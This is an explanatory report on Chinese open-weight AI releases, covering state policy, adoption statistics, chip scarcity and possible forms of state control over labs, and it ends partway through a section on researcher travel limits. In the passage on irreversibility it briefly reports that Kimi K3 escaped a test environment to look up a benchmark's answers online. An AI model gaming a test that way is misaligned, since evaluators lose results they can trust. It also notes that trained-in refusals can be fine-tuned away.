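# What Chinese state consolidation of AI labs would mean for open-weight model releases

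## Open-weight models and the Chinese companies that release them

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer lets anyone download, run and modify. Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish the strongest open-weight models, and China's leaders have endorsed the practice. The leading American developers mostly keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them.

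Chinese companies decide model by model whether to release the weights, and the state could take over those decisions. In the strongest form of consolidation, it would pool the companies' staff and computing power in a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Such a project might end the releases, but a halt would not by itself show that the state had consolidated the labs. A government can control what a company publishes without owning the company, and a company can keep a model closed for its own reasons.

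### Weights, API access and open source

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the developer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or fragment of a word), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. DeepSeek repeated this over 33 trillion tokens for the larger of its 2026 models. The trained model's abilities, from grammar to programming, depend on the final values of the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or permission.

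Most users reach a model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the provider's servers and receive answers. The weights stay on those servers. A model is closed if outsiders can use it only in this way or cannot use it at all. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was briefly closed in this sense. Moonshot opened API access in mid-July 2026 but held the weights back until 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that developers could not inspect, modify or run the model themselves during that time.

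Chinese companies and officials usually call these models "open source", which overstates what the developers release. In ordinary software, the term means that the programmer publishes the human-readable code, from which anyone can rebuild the program. An equivalent AI release would include the training data and training code. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of the Chinese developers, reports that many people argue for this stricter standard but few developers meet it. People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, acknowledges in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) that "open source" in AI primarily means open weights. Someone who downloads the weights can use the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own material. They cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went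 into it, and the weights do not give them the means to build its successor.

The legal terms vary too. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT License, a standard software licence that allows almost any use, including commercial use and redistribution. Moonshot used the same text for Kimi K2 in July 2025 but added a condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, prominently display the name "Kimi K2" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence, according to its download page (Moonshot AI, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). Terms like these restrain companies that a court can reach, but they do not stop a copy of the model from working.

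### Why publication is irreversible

A provider can withdraw API access within hours. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its top models, Mythos and Fable, in June 2026 after the Trump administration imposed export controls. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) notes that open models cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them. The developer can delete the files from its own page, but every copy elsewhere keeps working. A halt, whoever orders it, can therefore only apply to models that are still unpublished.

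A developer that releases a model's weights also loses most of its protection against misuse. A company that serves a model from its own machines can screen requests and answers, close the accounts of abusive customers, and replace a faulty model overnight, but these safeguards are not part of the weights. DeepSeek acknowledges the problem in a risk policy of 3 December 2026. As 刘 (2026) explained in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the company's control over later use weakens once the weights are out, and the guardrails on its servers do not come with them. DeepSeek therefore assesses downloads and online services separately. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it switches off the server-side safeguards when testing any model it plans to publish, because other people will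 be able to run the model without them.

The weights do carry whatever the developer trained into them, such as a tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune that tendency away. Leaving the dangerous knowledge out is a sturdier approach. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the open release. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the release version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. The cuts therefore took back a fairly small part of what the new training had added. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid extending what freely available models could already do, which is more modest than making the model harmless. By its count, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%,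 above the released version but below the uncut one.

Moonshot's reasoning shows how one company's irreversible release can influence others, because developers judge their own releases against the models already public. Irreversibility also means that a developer can't withdraw published weights when a problem is found later. Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, but its weights had been public since July.

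### The releases so far

Chinese open-weight models drew wide attention in January 2025 with DeepSeek's R1, which works through problems step by step before it answers. R1's performance and low cost shocked investors, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the biggest single-day loss of any company in US stock market history. Other Chinese developers were already publishing weights, and more joined them. Meinhardt and colleagues found that by December 2025, 22 open models from five Chinese labs ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers. They warn that developers can game such rankings, but gaming alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 22 places.

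The models grew quickly in 2026. In late April DeepSeek launched V4, its first model with more than a trillion parameters. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two versions, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Z.ai followed in June with GLM-5.2. According to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, V4-Pro shared the size record among Chinese models for a few months with LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan.

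Kimi K3 followed, with 2.8 trillion parameters, three quarters more than V4-Pro. It became the largest open-weight model in the world when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Moonshot also released a technical report and three pieces of the software infrastructure it had used in training, which is more than most open-weight releases include, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Alibaba responded on 3 August by launching Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, on its cloud service and promising the weights for the following week. Quartz (2026) noted that this was the first time Alibaba had opened a model of that scale, and the weights are now public.

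Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and API on 23 October. The weights were available by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3 but had much more training, and its hacking score was 81%, up from 33.3% for K3. Parameter count alone therefore doesn't show how capable a model is, and a rule that regulated releases only by size would have treated the two models the same.

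K3, Qwen3.8-Max and K3.1 Pro all came out first as a paid service and then, a week or two later, as a download. That interval is the last chance for the developer, or an official with authority over the developer, to withhold the weights.

### The companies

The developers fall roughly into start-ups and large technology firms. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, and Moonshot, from Beijing, are start-ups, as is Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. MiniMax also began as a start-up and is now listed in Hong Kong. These companies have less computing power than the large firms and tend to focus on one flagship model at a time. If one of them kept its flagship closed, it would therefore be withholding most of what it has to offer.

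Alibaba is the most important of the large firms. It sells cloud computing, so it can earn money from customers who run its open models on its servers, and it can afford to build a family of models in many sizes. It publishes many of them and keeps some closed. Tencent, Baidu and Huawei also have cloud businesses and open models. Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 series in June 2025, though its chief executive had until then been among China's strongest advocates of closed models. Companies in less related businesses, such as Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi, have also built models with over a trillion parameters.

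ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and one of China's biggest AI developers, is the major exception. It has released some open models but keeps its main ones closed. A general halt to open releases would force the other developers to work the way ByteDance already does as a private company.

Because customers can download their flagship models for free, the start-ups make money by selling API access to their models, finished products such as AI agents, and help with fine-tuning. Meinhardt and colleagues considered the long-term viability of these business models uncertain.

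### Who can run the largest models

Anyone with an internet connection can download Kimi K3. The files total 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per parameter. To run the model at a usable speed, a computer has to hold nearly all of that in fast memory. An ordinary laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill the memory of roughly 50 to 100 laptops.

The large Chinese models reduce the arithmetic with a design called mixture of experts, which divides the network into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time, about 3%, and Qwen3.8-Max uses 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion, about 4%. This greatly reduces the computation for each answer but does little to reduce the memory needed, because the next token may use different parts and all of them have to be ready. V4-Pro also processes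 long documents more efficiently than its predecessor, V3.2. With an input of a million tokens, it needs 27% of the computation per token and a tenth of the memory for keeping track of the text, but all of its weights still have to fit in memory.

In practice that means a data center. NVIDIA wrote its instructions for running Qwen3.8-Max for a rack-sized system containing 72 of its AI chips. Few universities have one to spare, and hardly any individuals do. In early December 2026, Alibaba released a smaller open-weight model called Qwen4-35B-A3B. The name indicates that it has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. If it were stored at roughly half a byte per parameter, as Kimi K3 is, it would take up about 20 gigabytes, which a well-equipped desktop computer can hold.

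Those who run the largest models themselves are therefore mostly companies, governments and well-funded laboratories, and everyone else uses them through a provider. Because the weights are public, cloud companies with no connection to the developer can run the models on their own machines and sell access on the terms the licence allows. A person with a laptop still has to use Kimi K3 over an API, much like a closed model, but the provider can be a company outside China, which would not need Moonshot's servers or Beijing's consent to keep the model running.

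## Official support for open weights and the influence it is meant to bring

Chinese officials endorsed open source in AI before there were any large language models to download. Their wording has changed little since 2017, although the models that companies publish are very different. Officials now apply that wording to the release of large language models' weights, a decision that had not come up when the wording was first written.

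### From the 2017 plan to the "AI+" opinions

The phrase goes back to the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), in which China's cabinet set goals for AI up to 2030. "Open-Source and Open" is one of the plan's four basic principles. Under it, the State Council called on companies, universities and research institutes to innovate together and share the results. The longest sentence in that paragraph is about moving technology between civilian and military use. The State Council mentioned other countries only at the end, in a line about taking part in global research. Under another principle, "Market-Dominant", it left the choice of technical approach largely to companies.

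Luong (2026) traces the idea from there into the 2021 five-year plan in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper places AI within an older Chinese policy of promoting open-source operating systems and development tools to make Chinese firms less dependent on foreign proprietary software.

In August 2025, seven months after DeepSeek released R1, the State Council issued practical instructions in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the "AI+" opinions. It told provinces and ministries to support open-source communities and reward contributors, and encouraged universities to count such work towards students' course credit and staff recognition. In a passage on global cooperation, the State Council described AI as an international public good, a phrase Chinese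 diplomats had used a month earlier in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). It also asked for AI technologies to be "open-source and accessible" and for help to the Global South.

National agencies and local governments have also backed open source. At a press conference on 29 August 2025, covered in CCTV+'s *China-AI/Global Cooperation* (2025), an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, promised to share technology with other countries along an "inclusive open-source development path". In December, Shanghai set a target of more than 200 high-quality open-source projects by 2027, according to China Daily's *Shanghai unveils action plan to boost establishment of open source system* (2025). Luong adds that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have all put millions into open-source AI.

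### The Shanghai speech of July 2026

Xi Jinping spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time on 17 July 2026. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) offered four observations on how countries should develop AI. In the first he urged them to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second he called for AI to be "secure and controllable", with laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it under human control. Near the end he also asked for better measures "to forestall loss of control".

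His specific promises were to developing countries. Over five years China would provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, set up application centres with six regional organisations, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system. None of them concerned releasing a model.

On the same day, the NDRC published an action plan, which Yicai's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026) prints in full. The third of its eight parts, a short paragraph, covers open source. In it, the NDRC encourages countries to build international open-source communities, promotes the sharing of general-purpose large models, algorithms and tools, and supports countries that adapt open models to local needs. It also proposes that countries jointly draw up compliance systems and security guidelines for open source.

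On 16 July, 29 countries had already signed an agreement to establish an organisation that could carry this out, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders. The NDRC did not mention WAICO in its plan, but Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". A Shanghai official said the city would use its position as host to promote open-source AI, according to the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026).

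Xi's next major statement, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, was vaguer. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, Xi (2026) called for "an open ecosystem for innovation" and the broad application of AI, but his passage on AI did not mention open source by name.

### Whether Xi "doubled down"

Some observers took the July speech as a decision in favour of open weights. Quartz (2026) reported that Xi had framed China as the leading advocate for open-source AI. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026), who edits DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, objects that this reading rests on a single line. Webster compares that line with the speech's line on security. Together the two lines resemble a formula that Xi has used since 2014, in which development is the foundation of security and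 security is a precondition of development. China's regulation on generative AI likewise commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security. Webster concludes from the speech that the leadership wants both open models and control but has not worked out how to balance them.

The history of the phrase supports Webster. It comes from the 2017 plan, whose drafters finished shortly after Google researchers published the paper that led to today's language models, so they cannot have been thinking of open weights. When Xi repeated the phrase in 2026, he was restating an established position that now covers open weights along with much else.

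Other specialists heard both messages in the speech. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded that Beijing was not ready to abandon open source, but she expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group noticed that safety, which used to come at the end of leaders' remarks, had moved up, although China still places only modest requirements on the underlying models. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said the speech contained Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. She was cautious about what he meant, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

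The government's actions before and after the speech fit Webster's reading better than they fit the headlines. Ten days before the speech, Reuters reported that regulators had met Alibaba, ByteDance and others to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including open-weight ones (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). Ten days after the speech, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 without hindrance. In October the government released draft export rules, which officials would have had little reason to write if they had settled on openness whatever the risk.

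### Permission, promotion and commitment

The claim that Beijing endorses open weights could mean that it permits the releases, promotes them, or has committed itself to letting them continue.

The Chinese government permits open-weight releases, as their continued publication shows. Webster points out that the government has the power to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, through law or by other means. Officials therefore cannot have regarded DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. They may judge a model with much stronger abilities in hacking or biology differently.

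Chinese authorities also do promote open source, but most of that support goes to things other than the strongest models. A student can earn course credit by repairing a software library, and Shanghai could reach its target of 200 projects without including any large language models. The NDRC's plan mentions general-purpose large models but sets no size, date or standard of performance for them. Beijing could withhold every model stronger than today's Kimi K3 and still promote open source in the ways all these documents describe.

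None of the texts contains a binding commitment. The NDRC's paragraph uses the verbs "encourage", "promote" and "support", and the State Council issued the "AI+" opinions to its subordinate governments as policy guidance. China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the aims of the WAICO agreement as cooperation, global governance and the beneficial, safe and equitable development of AI, and mentions no duty to share models. If Beijing ended the releases, it would break no enforceable promise, but it would damage its relations with governments that had believed the talk of a public good.

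Webster expects officials to curb open releases only when security risks that they cannot reduce outweigh the economic and reputational gains. If so, how long the policy lasts depends more on the size of those gains than on Xi's phrasing.

### Foreign developers who build on Chinese models

The most direct gain is that people abroad come to depend on Chinese technology. A developer chooses an open model as a base, fine-tunes it, writes software around it and learns its quirks. When a new version appears, staying with the same model family takes the least effort. Luong describes this as a feedback loop in which adoption leads to improvements, which attract more users.

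American law does little to restrict open weights. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government withdrew it before it took effect. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, conclude that the US government currently has no legal tool for controlling weights, though by July 2026 there was discussion in Washington of banning open models by country of origin.

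Most evidence on adoption comes from Hugging Face, an American company whose website is the main place for sharing open models. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese open-weight models made up 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.86% for American ones, the first time China had led on this measure, according to Choo, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report put China's share at 41%, according to Long in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The two studies probably assign models to countries in different ways, so the difference between their figures is not a reliable measure of growth. In the six months to mid-August 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family, 418 million of Google's open models and 227 million of Meta's, according to Zhang (2026) in *Alibaba's open-source AI model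 Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*.

China's industry ministry counts more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open models, a total that an official announced in July, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). Such totals are a poor guide to influence, because a server can add to the count whenever it restarts and fetches the same file again, and a person who downloads a model may never run it. Downloads are also very unevenly spread. Tencent Tech's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) reports, citing Hugging Face's summer report, that 1.5% of the site's model pages account for 99.2% of downloads. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters have 83% of all downloads to date, while those with more than 100 billion, which include every Chinese flagship, have 1%.

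Derivative models, which developers make by modifying an existing one, are better evidence because making them takes some work. Luong puts the derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face at over 100,000 by the end of 2025, more than any Western family had. The figure had passed 150,000 by August 2026, according to TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), and 170,000 by 1 December, according to ifeng's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen team claimed over 300,000 in August, twice Hugging Face's figure for the same month. Even the lower count is too high. The Commission staff who tallied derivatives for Luong's paper included merged models and compressed copies that do nothing new, and 85.6% of all models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

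The clearest data on a single country come from South Korea, where the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea examined 1,845 models that accounts based there published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports that 49.3% were built on Chinese models, 35.9% on American ones and 14.9% on South Korean ones. The Chinese share had been 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025. Qwen alone was the base for 864 of the models, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and all other Chinese developers combined accounted for only about 45. In South Korea, at least, China's influence through derivatives comes almost entirely from one company, the one that publishes models in many sizes.

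The same study shows how quickly developers can switch models. American models were the base for 79.5% of South Korean releases in 2023, so the American share fell by more than half in under three years. This suggests that habits and accumulated software don't tie developers firmly to a model family, since Meta and Google would otherwise have kept more of them. Chinese labs now hold a similar position and could lose it in the same way.

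AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, chose Qwen over Meta's Llama as the base for Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, its latest model for Southeast Asian languages, released in late 2025. Choo also reports that Malaysia plans to build its domestic AI ecosystem on DeepSeek. These governments are choosing Chinese technology for national projects, which matters more than anonymous downloads. But AI Singapore retrained the model for its own purposes, holds the weights, and can choose a different base next time.

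OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies, tracks actual use by counting the tokens that each model processes. Its six most popular models in mid-2026 were all Chinese, according to Long. People's Daily puts the use of Chinese models there at 119.1 trillion tokens in the week of 9 to 15 November, the 29th week in a row that they led. That comes to 17 trillion a day, about a thirtieth of the 500 trillion that the newspaper gives for daily token use within China. OpenRouter is one small channel, and cheap models do well there because customers can switch at will, but those customers still chose to run Chinese models.

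### Rules that travel with the technology

Some Chinese scholars hope that open models will also spread China's rules for AI. Zhang Huibin, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argued with Xu Lei in June 2026 that countries that adopt Chinese open models as a public good will also "naturally accept" the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules alone. Cheung and Wang, who translate the passage, present it as an unusually frank account of the conditions attached to China's offer.

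Open weights could bring China influence in several ways. A country that builds its public services on Qwen will tend to adopt the file formats, testing tools and safety checks that suit Qwen, and its engineers will bring those habits to international standards meetings. The NDRC's plan would help, since it proposes that countries write open-source security guidelines together and align their technical standards. Choo also notes that Chinese developers train their models to avoid answers that run counter to government policy, and a foreign company that never changes this behaviour will pass it on to its customers.

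So far this influence is mostly a hope. Cheung and Wang give no example of a country that changed a law or a standard because it used a Chinese model. Developers can also fine-tune a model to remove trained-in refusals they dislike. Schaefer observes that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations have not been especially successful, and wants to see a broader range of countries join WAICO before believing in it. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity and equality ahead of its political preferences. Costigan cites Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own data and in traditional characters, which Beijing is unlikely to welcome.

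Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched about a decade earlier to lend to developing countries. They see an advantage in offering models instead of loans, because users already have the models, while loans take years to arrange. However, models give Beijing less leverage. A lender can attach conditions to each payment and stop paying if the borrower ignores them, but once a government has downloaded a model's weights, Beijing can only withhold later models.

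### Scarce computing power

China's developers have far less computing power than their American rivals. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of America's computing power, which puts it two years behind. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China was up to $98 billion, still less than a third of the American figure. The gap between the largest training runs was even wider. In 2025 xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

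Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing makes up for this in software, by releasing models and letting developers around the world improve them. The argument fits model weights less well than ordinary open-source programs, where an outsider can correct a faulty line and the owner can copy the correction into the next version. Someone who fine-tunes Qwen for legal documents produces a separate set of weights, which Alibaba cannot simply paste into the next Qwen. Outsiders also find faults, publish techniques and write software that runs the models faster, but none of this replaces the computing power needed to train a new model from scratch.

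Sharing among Chinese developers probably helps more, because each company saves computing power by using what the others have published. DeepSeek built one of its smaller reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on Qwen, so it did not have to pay for the initial training. DeepSeek reported that the model outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance fine-tuned a small Qwen model to caption videos, and in late 2025 the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face.

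Publishing a model's weights also lets other companies serve it to customers on their own machines. Webster mentions that the chip shortage makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to answer users' requests and train their next models at the same time. When customers run Kimi K3 on an American cloud, Moonshot has more of its own chips free for research. This benefit is immediate, unlike the hoped-for improvements from outsiders, and is greatest for the newest and most popular models.

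It is hard to tell how much all this achieves. The models lag by much less than Liang's two years. Hugging Face's autumn report put the leading open models two to five months behind closed models with similar scores, and Webster gives about six months as the consensus in Silicon Valley. Something is clearly compensating for the missing chips, but openness is only one possible explanation. Chinese developers have designed more efficient models, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused some of these developers of distillation, in this case training their own models on Claude's answers. A developer can do both without publishing anything. ByteDance became one of China's biggest AI developers under the same chip restrictions while keeping its main models closed.

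### Chips tuned to published weights

Nvidia's strength rests partly on CUDA, the programming platform that most AI developers have used for years. To persuade developers to leave it, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers must show that popular models run well on their hardware. If a model's weights are public, a chipmaker's engineers can run it, find the slow steps and rewrite them without waiting for the model's developer to cooperate. Liang told investors that Chinese products were rapidly dismantling CUDA's advantage, although it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and production capacity remains a constraint.

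Anyone can do this tuning, including American chipmakers. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model pages on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, more than any other organisation, and Hugging Face said many of these were versions optimised for the companies' own chips. Open weights therefore give Chinese chipmakers a chance to catch up in software, but also help Nvidia, their strongest competitor, to stay ahead.

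The chipmakers also do not need the weights to be published. Alibaba or DeepSeek could give Huawei a model's weights under a confidential contract, and a state that had consolidated the companies could order them to do so. Publication matters more abroad, where a government or company that bought Chinese chips would want a strong model to run on them.

### The "two loops"

Luong's paper makes the most ambitious case for the strategy. The first loop it describes is the digital one above, in which developers adapt open models and build on each other's results. The second is physical. A factory fine-tunes an open model to inspect products and installs it on the production line. Its cameras and sensors then collect data that aren't available on the internet, which the factory uses to improve the model so that it can do harder work. In Luong's example, a factory in Guangdong used data from high-definition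 cameras to improve quality inspection, cutting repair rates by 20% and saving more than a million yuan ($140,000) a year.

Small models connect the two loops. A factory inspection system, for example, can use a small vision model on cheap hardware to recognise scratches on display panels. Luong concludes that American export controls miss this part of the competition because they restrict the advanced chips needed for the largest training runs. China has more factories than any other country, and they can adapt Chinese open models for free. The electronics maker BOE, for instance, told People's Daily that it had built its own model for display manufacturing on domestic open-source models and was using it in factories across the country.

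The second loop is weakened, however, by the factory's ownership of the data. BOE has no obvious reason to give records of its production faults to Alibaba, let alone to a competitor, so a better inspection model at BOE does not automatically lead to a better Qwen. Luong acknowledges that China's data security law limits sharing between companies, and quotes Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, complaining that the country's high-quality data are "fragmented and scattered". The state has set up a national data registry and now lets companies record data as assets on their balance sheets, but Luong does not show that industrial data are reaching model developers in quantity. Luong also leaves open whether China chose openness out of preference or because it lacked chips. If it lacked chips, the policy could change once it had them.

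The physical loop gives no reason to share models abroad, because its factories are in China and Chinese companies could supply them with models under domestic licences. Foreign access matters to the digital loop, where developers abroad contribute to the shared body of work.

### Cloud sales and lower prices

Officials and companies also expect foreign users of free models to buy Chinese services. Tan describes overseas adoption as a route to new export markets for Chinese chips, cloud computing and AI infrastructure. China's semiconductor exports were worth 122% more in June 2026 than a year before, and its computing equipment exports 53% more, but Tan links both increases to the worldwide boom in AI investment. Both would probably have risen substantially without open models. Webster says only that Qwen users might send more business to China's cloud companies.

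Chinese labs earn little revenue relative to what their models can do, partly because their prices are low. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in a test of web page design that Hugging Face cites. Its list price was $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5, so Z.ai has to sell about eleven times as many tokens to take in the same amount. Many customers pay Chinese companies nothing. According to TMTPost, more than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters carry permissive licences, which generally let other cloud companies host them for free. Webster reports that Moonshot and Alibaba have started to ask outside providers for a share of the providers' revenue, which suggests that the two companies consider the lost income worth recovering.

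Low prices may serve the state even when they do little for the companies. Webster suggests that leaders in Beijing who resent American chip controls may like to see cheap, capable Chinese models undercut expensive American ones. There is some sign of this undercutting in how businesses buy AI. Long describes a practice called model routing, in which a company sends simple tasks to cheap models and keeps the most expensive for complex reasoning and critical code. On Vercel, a platform for web developers, open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026, while closed models increasingly served the expensive end of the market. Open models are therefore taking volume from American companies, but so far much less of the valuable work.

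The models also bring China prestige, though this is hard to measure. DeepSeek's R1 showed that China was closer to the American developers than most people had thought. When Hugging Face investigated an attack on its systems by American AI agents in July 2026, it used a Chinese model. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports this along with chief executive Clem Delangue's view that American laboratories are building in silos. Hugging Face depends on open models, but its choice of a Chinese model was still good publicity for China.

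### Which gains need the newest models

Prestige depends on publishing models close to the best. A free model two years out of date would have startled nobody in July 2026, and it would put little pressure on American prices for difficult work. The relief for start-ups short of chips also comes mainly from new flagships, because those are the models customers are queuing to use. One important form of foreign dependence, building new models on Chinese ones, relies mainly on flagships too. According to Tencent Tech, most of the open models with over 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. If the Chinese flagships stopped, American developers could turn to large American models such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion parameters, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion.

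Much of the broader adoption is of smaller models, which account for nearly all downloads and for the kind of factory work that Luong describes. In South Korea, the derivatives come almost entirely from Qwen, the family with the widest range of sizes. Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, gained popularity faster than any other model in Hugging Face's history. It has about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3. Beijing could hold back the largest models and keep most of these users for some time if Alibaba kept publishing good small ones. Small models improve from year to year, though, and developers often train them on the answers of larger ones. A company could still do that internally with a closed flagship.

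Chip tuning and cloud sales fall in between. Chinese chipmakers need access to new models, but a private agreement would give them that. An open flagship model brings visitors to a cloud company, but the company can charge more for a closed one. That is probably why Alibaba offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a paid service earlier in 2026. It returned to publishing its largest models with Qwen 3.8.

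China's influence over standards depends on what users expect to receive next. A ministry in Southeast Asia that already has Qwen's weights can ignore Chinese guidelines without losing anything, unless it is counting on a better Qwen the following year. If Beijing restricted only the flagships, a ministry that used small models would have no reason to change its plans, but a government that had planned its public services around Kimi K3's successors would have to find other models or accept Beijing's terms for access.

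## What state consolidation of AI companies could consist of

State consolidation means that the state starts making decisions about a company's research, staff, computing power or releases. It can do this in at least six ways, which the table lists roughly in order of how much of the company's business the state would take over.

| Form of consolidation | Who decides on publishing weights | Does it exist in China today? |
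|---|---|---|
| Rules on what companies may release | The company, subject to an official veto | In draft |
| Limits on staff | The company | Yes, including at Alibaba and DeepSeek |
| State shareholdings | Whoever holds the votes | Yes, as minority stakes |
| State allocation of computing power | The company, unless the state attaches conditions | In part, through subsidies |
| Joint project under state direction | The project's leadership, at least for the joint model | None publicly known |
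| Formal nationalisation | The state, or managers it appoints | Not at the leading private developers |

The state can adopt any of these without the others, and their order indicates little about their effect on releases. A rule on publication would not change a company's owners, staff or machines, but it could end open-weight releases faster than a large state shareholding would.

### An official veto over releases

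DeepSeek currently decides for itself whether to release a model's weights. Under its risk policy of 3 December 2026, an internal ethics committee must approve the release of weights for any model in the top two of its three risk levels. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, legal affairs, policy and model development, and it can bring in outside experts. 刘, who reported these details, lists no government official among the members.

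A release rule would place an official above such a committee. DeepSeek could still choose what to build and keep a model closed, but it would need the official's approval to publish one. The draft export catalogue of October 2026 is a step toward such a rule. Enforcing a veto would require few new procedures inside DeepSeek, because the company already pauses to review its strongest models before publishing them.

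### Travel limits on researchers

Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before travelling abroad. The story, which ThePrint ran in full as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately verify it.

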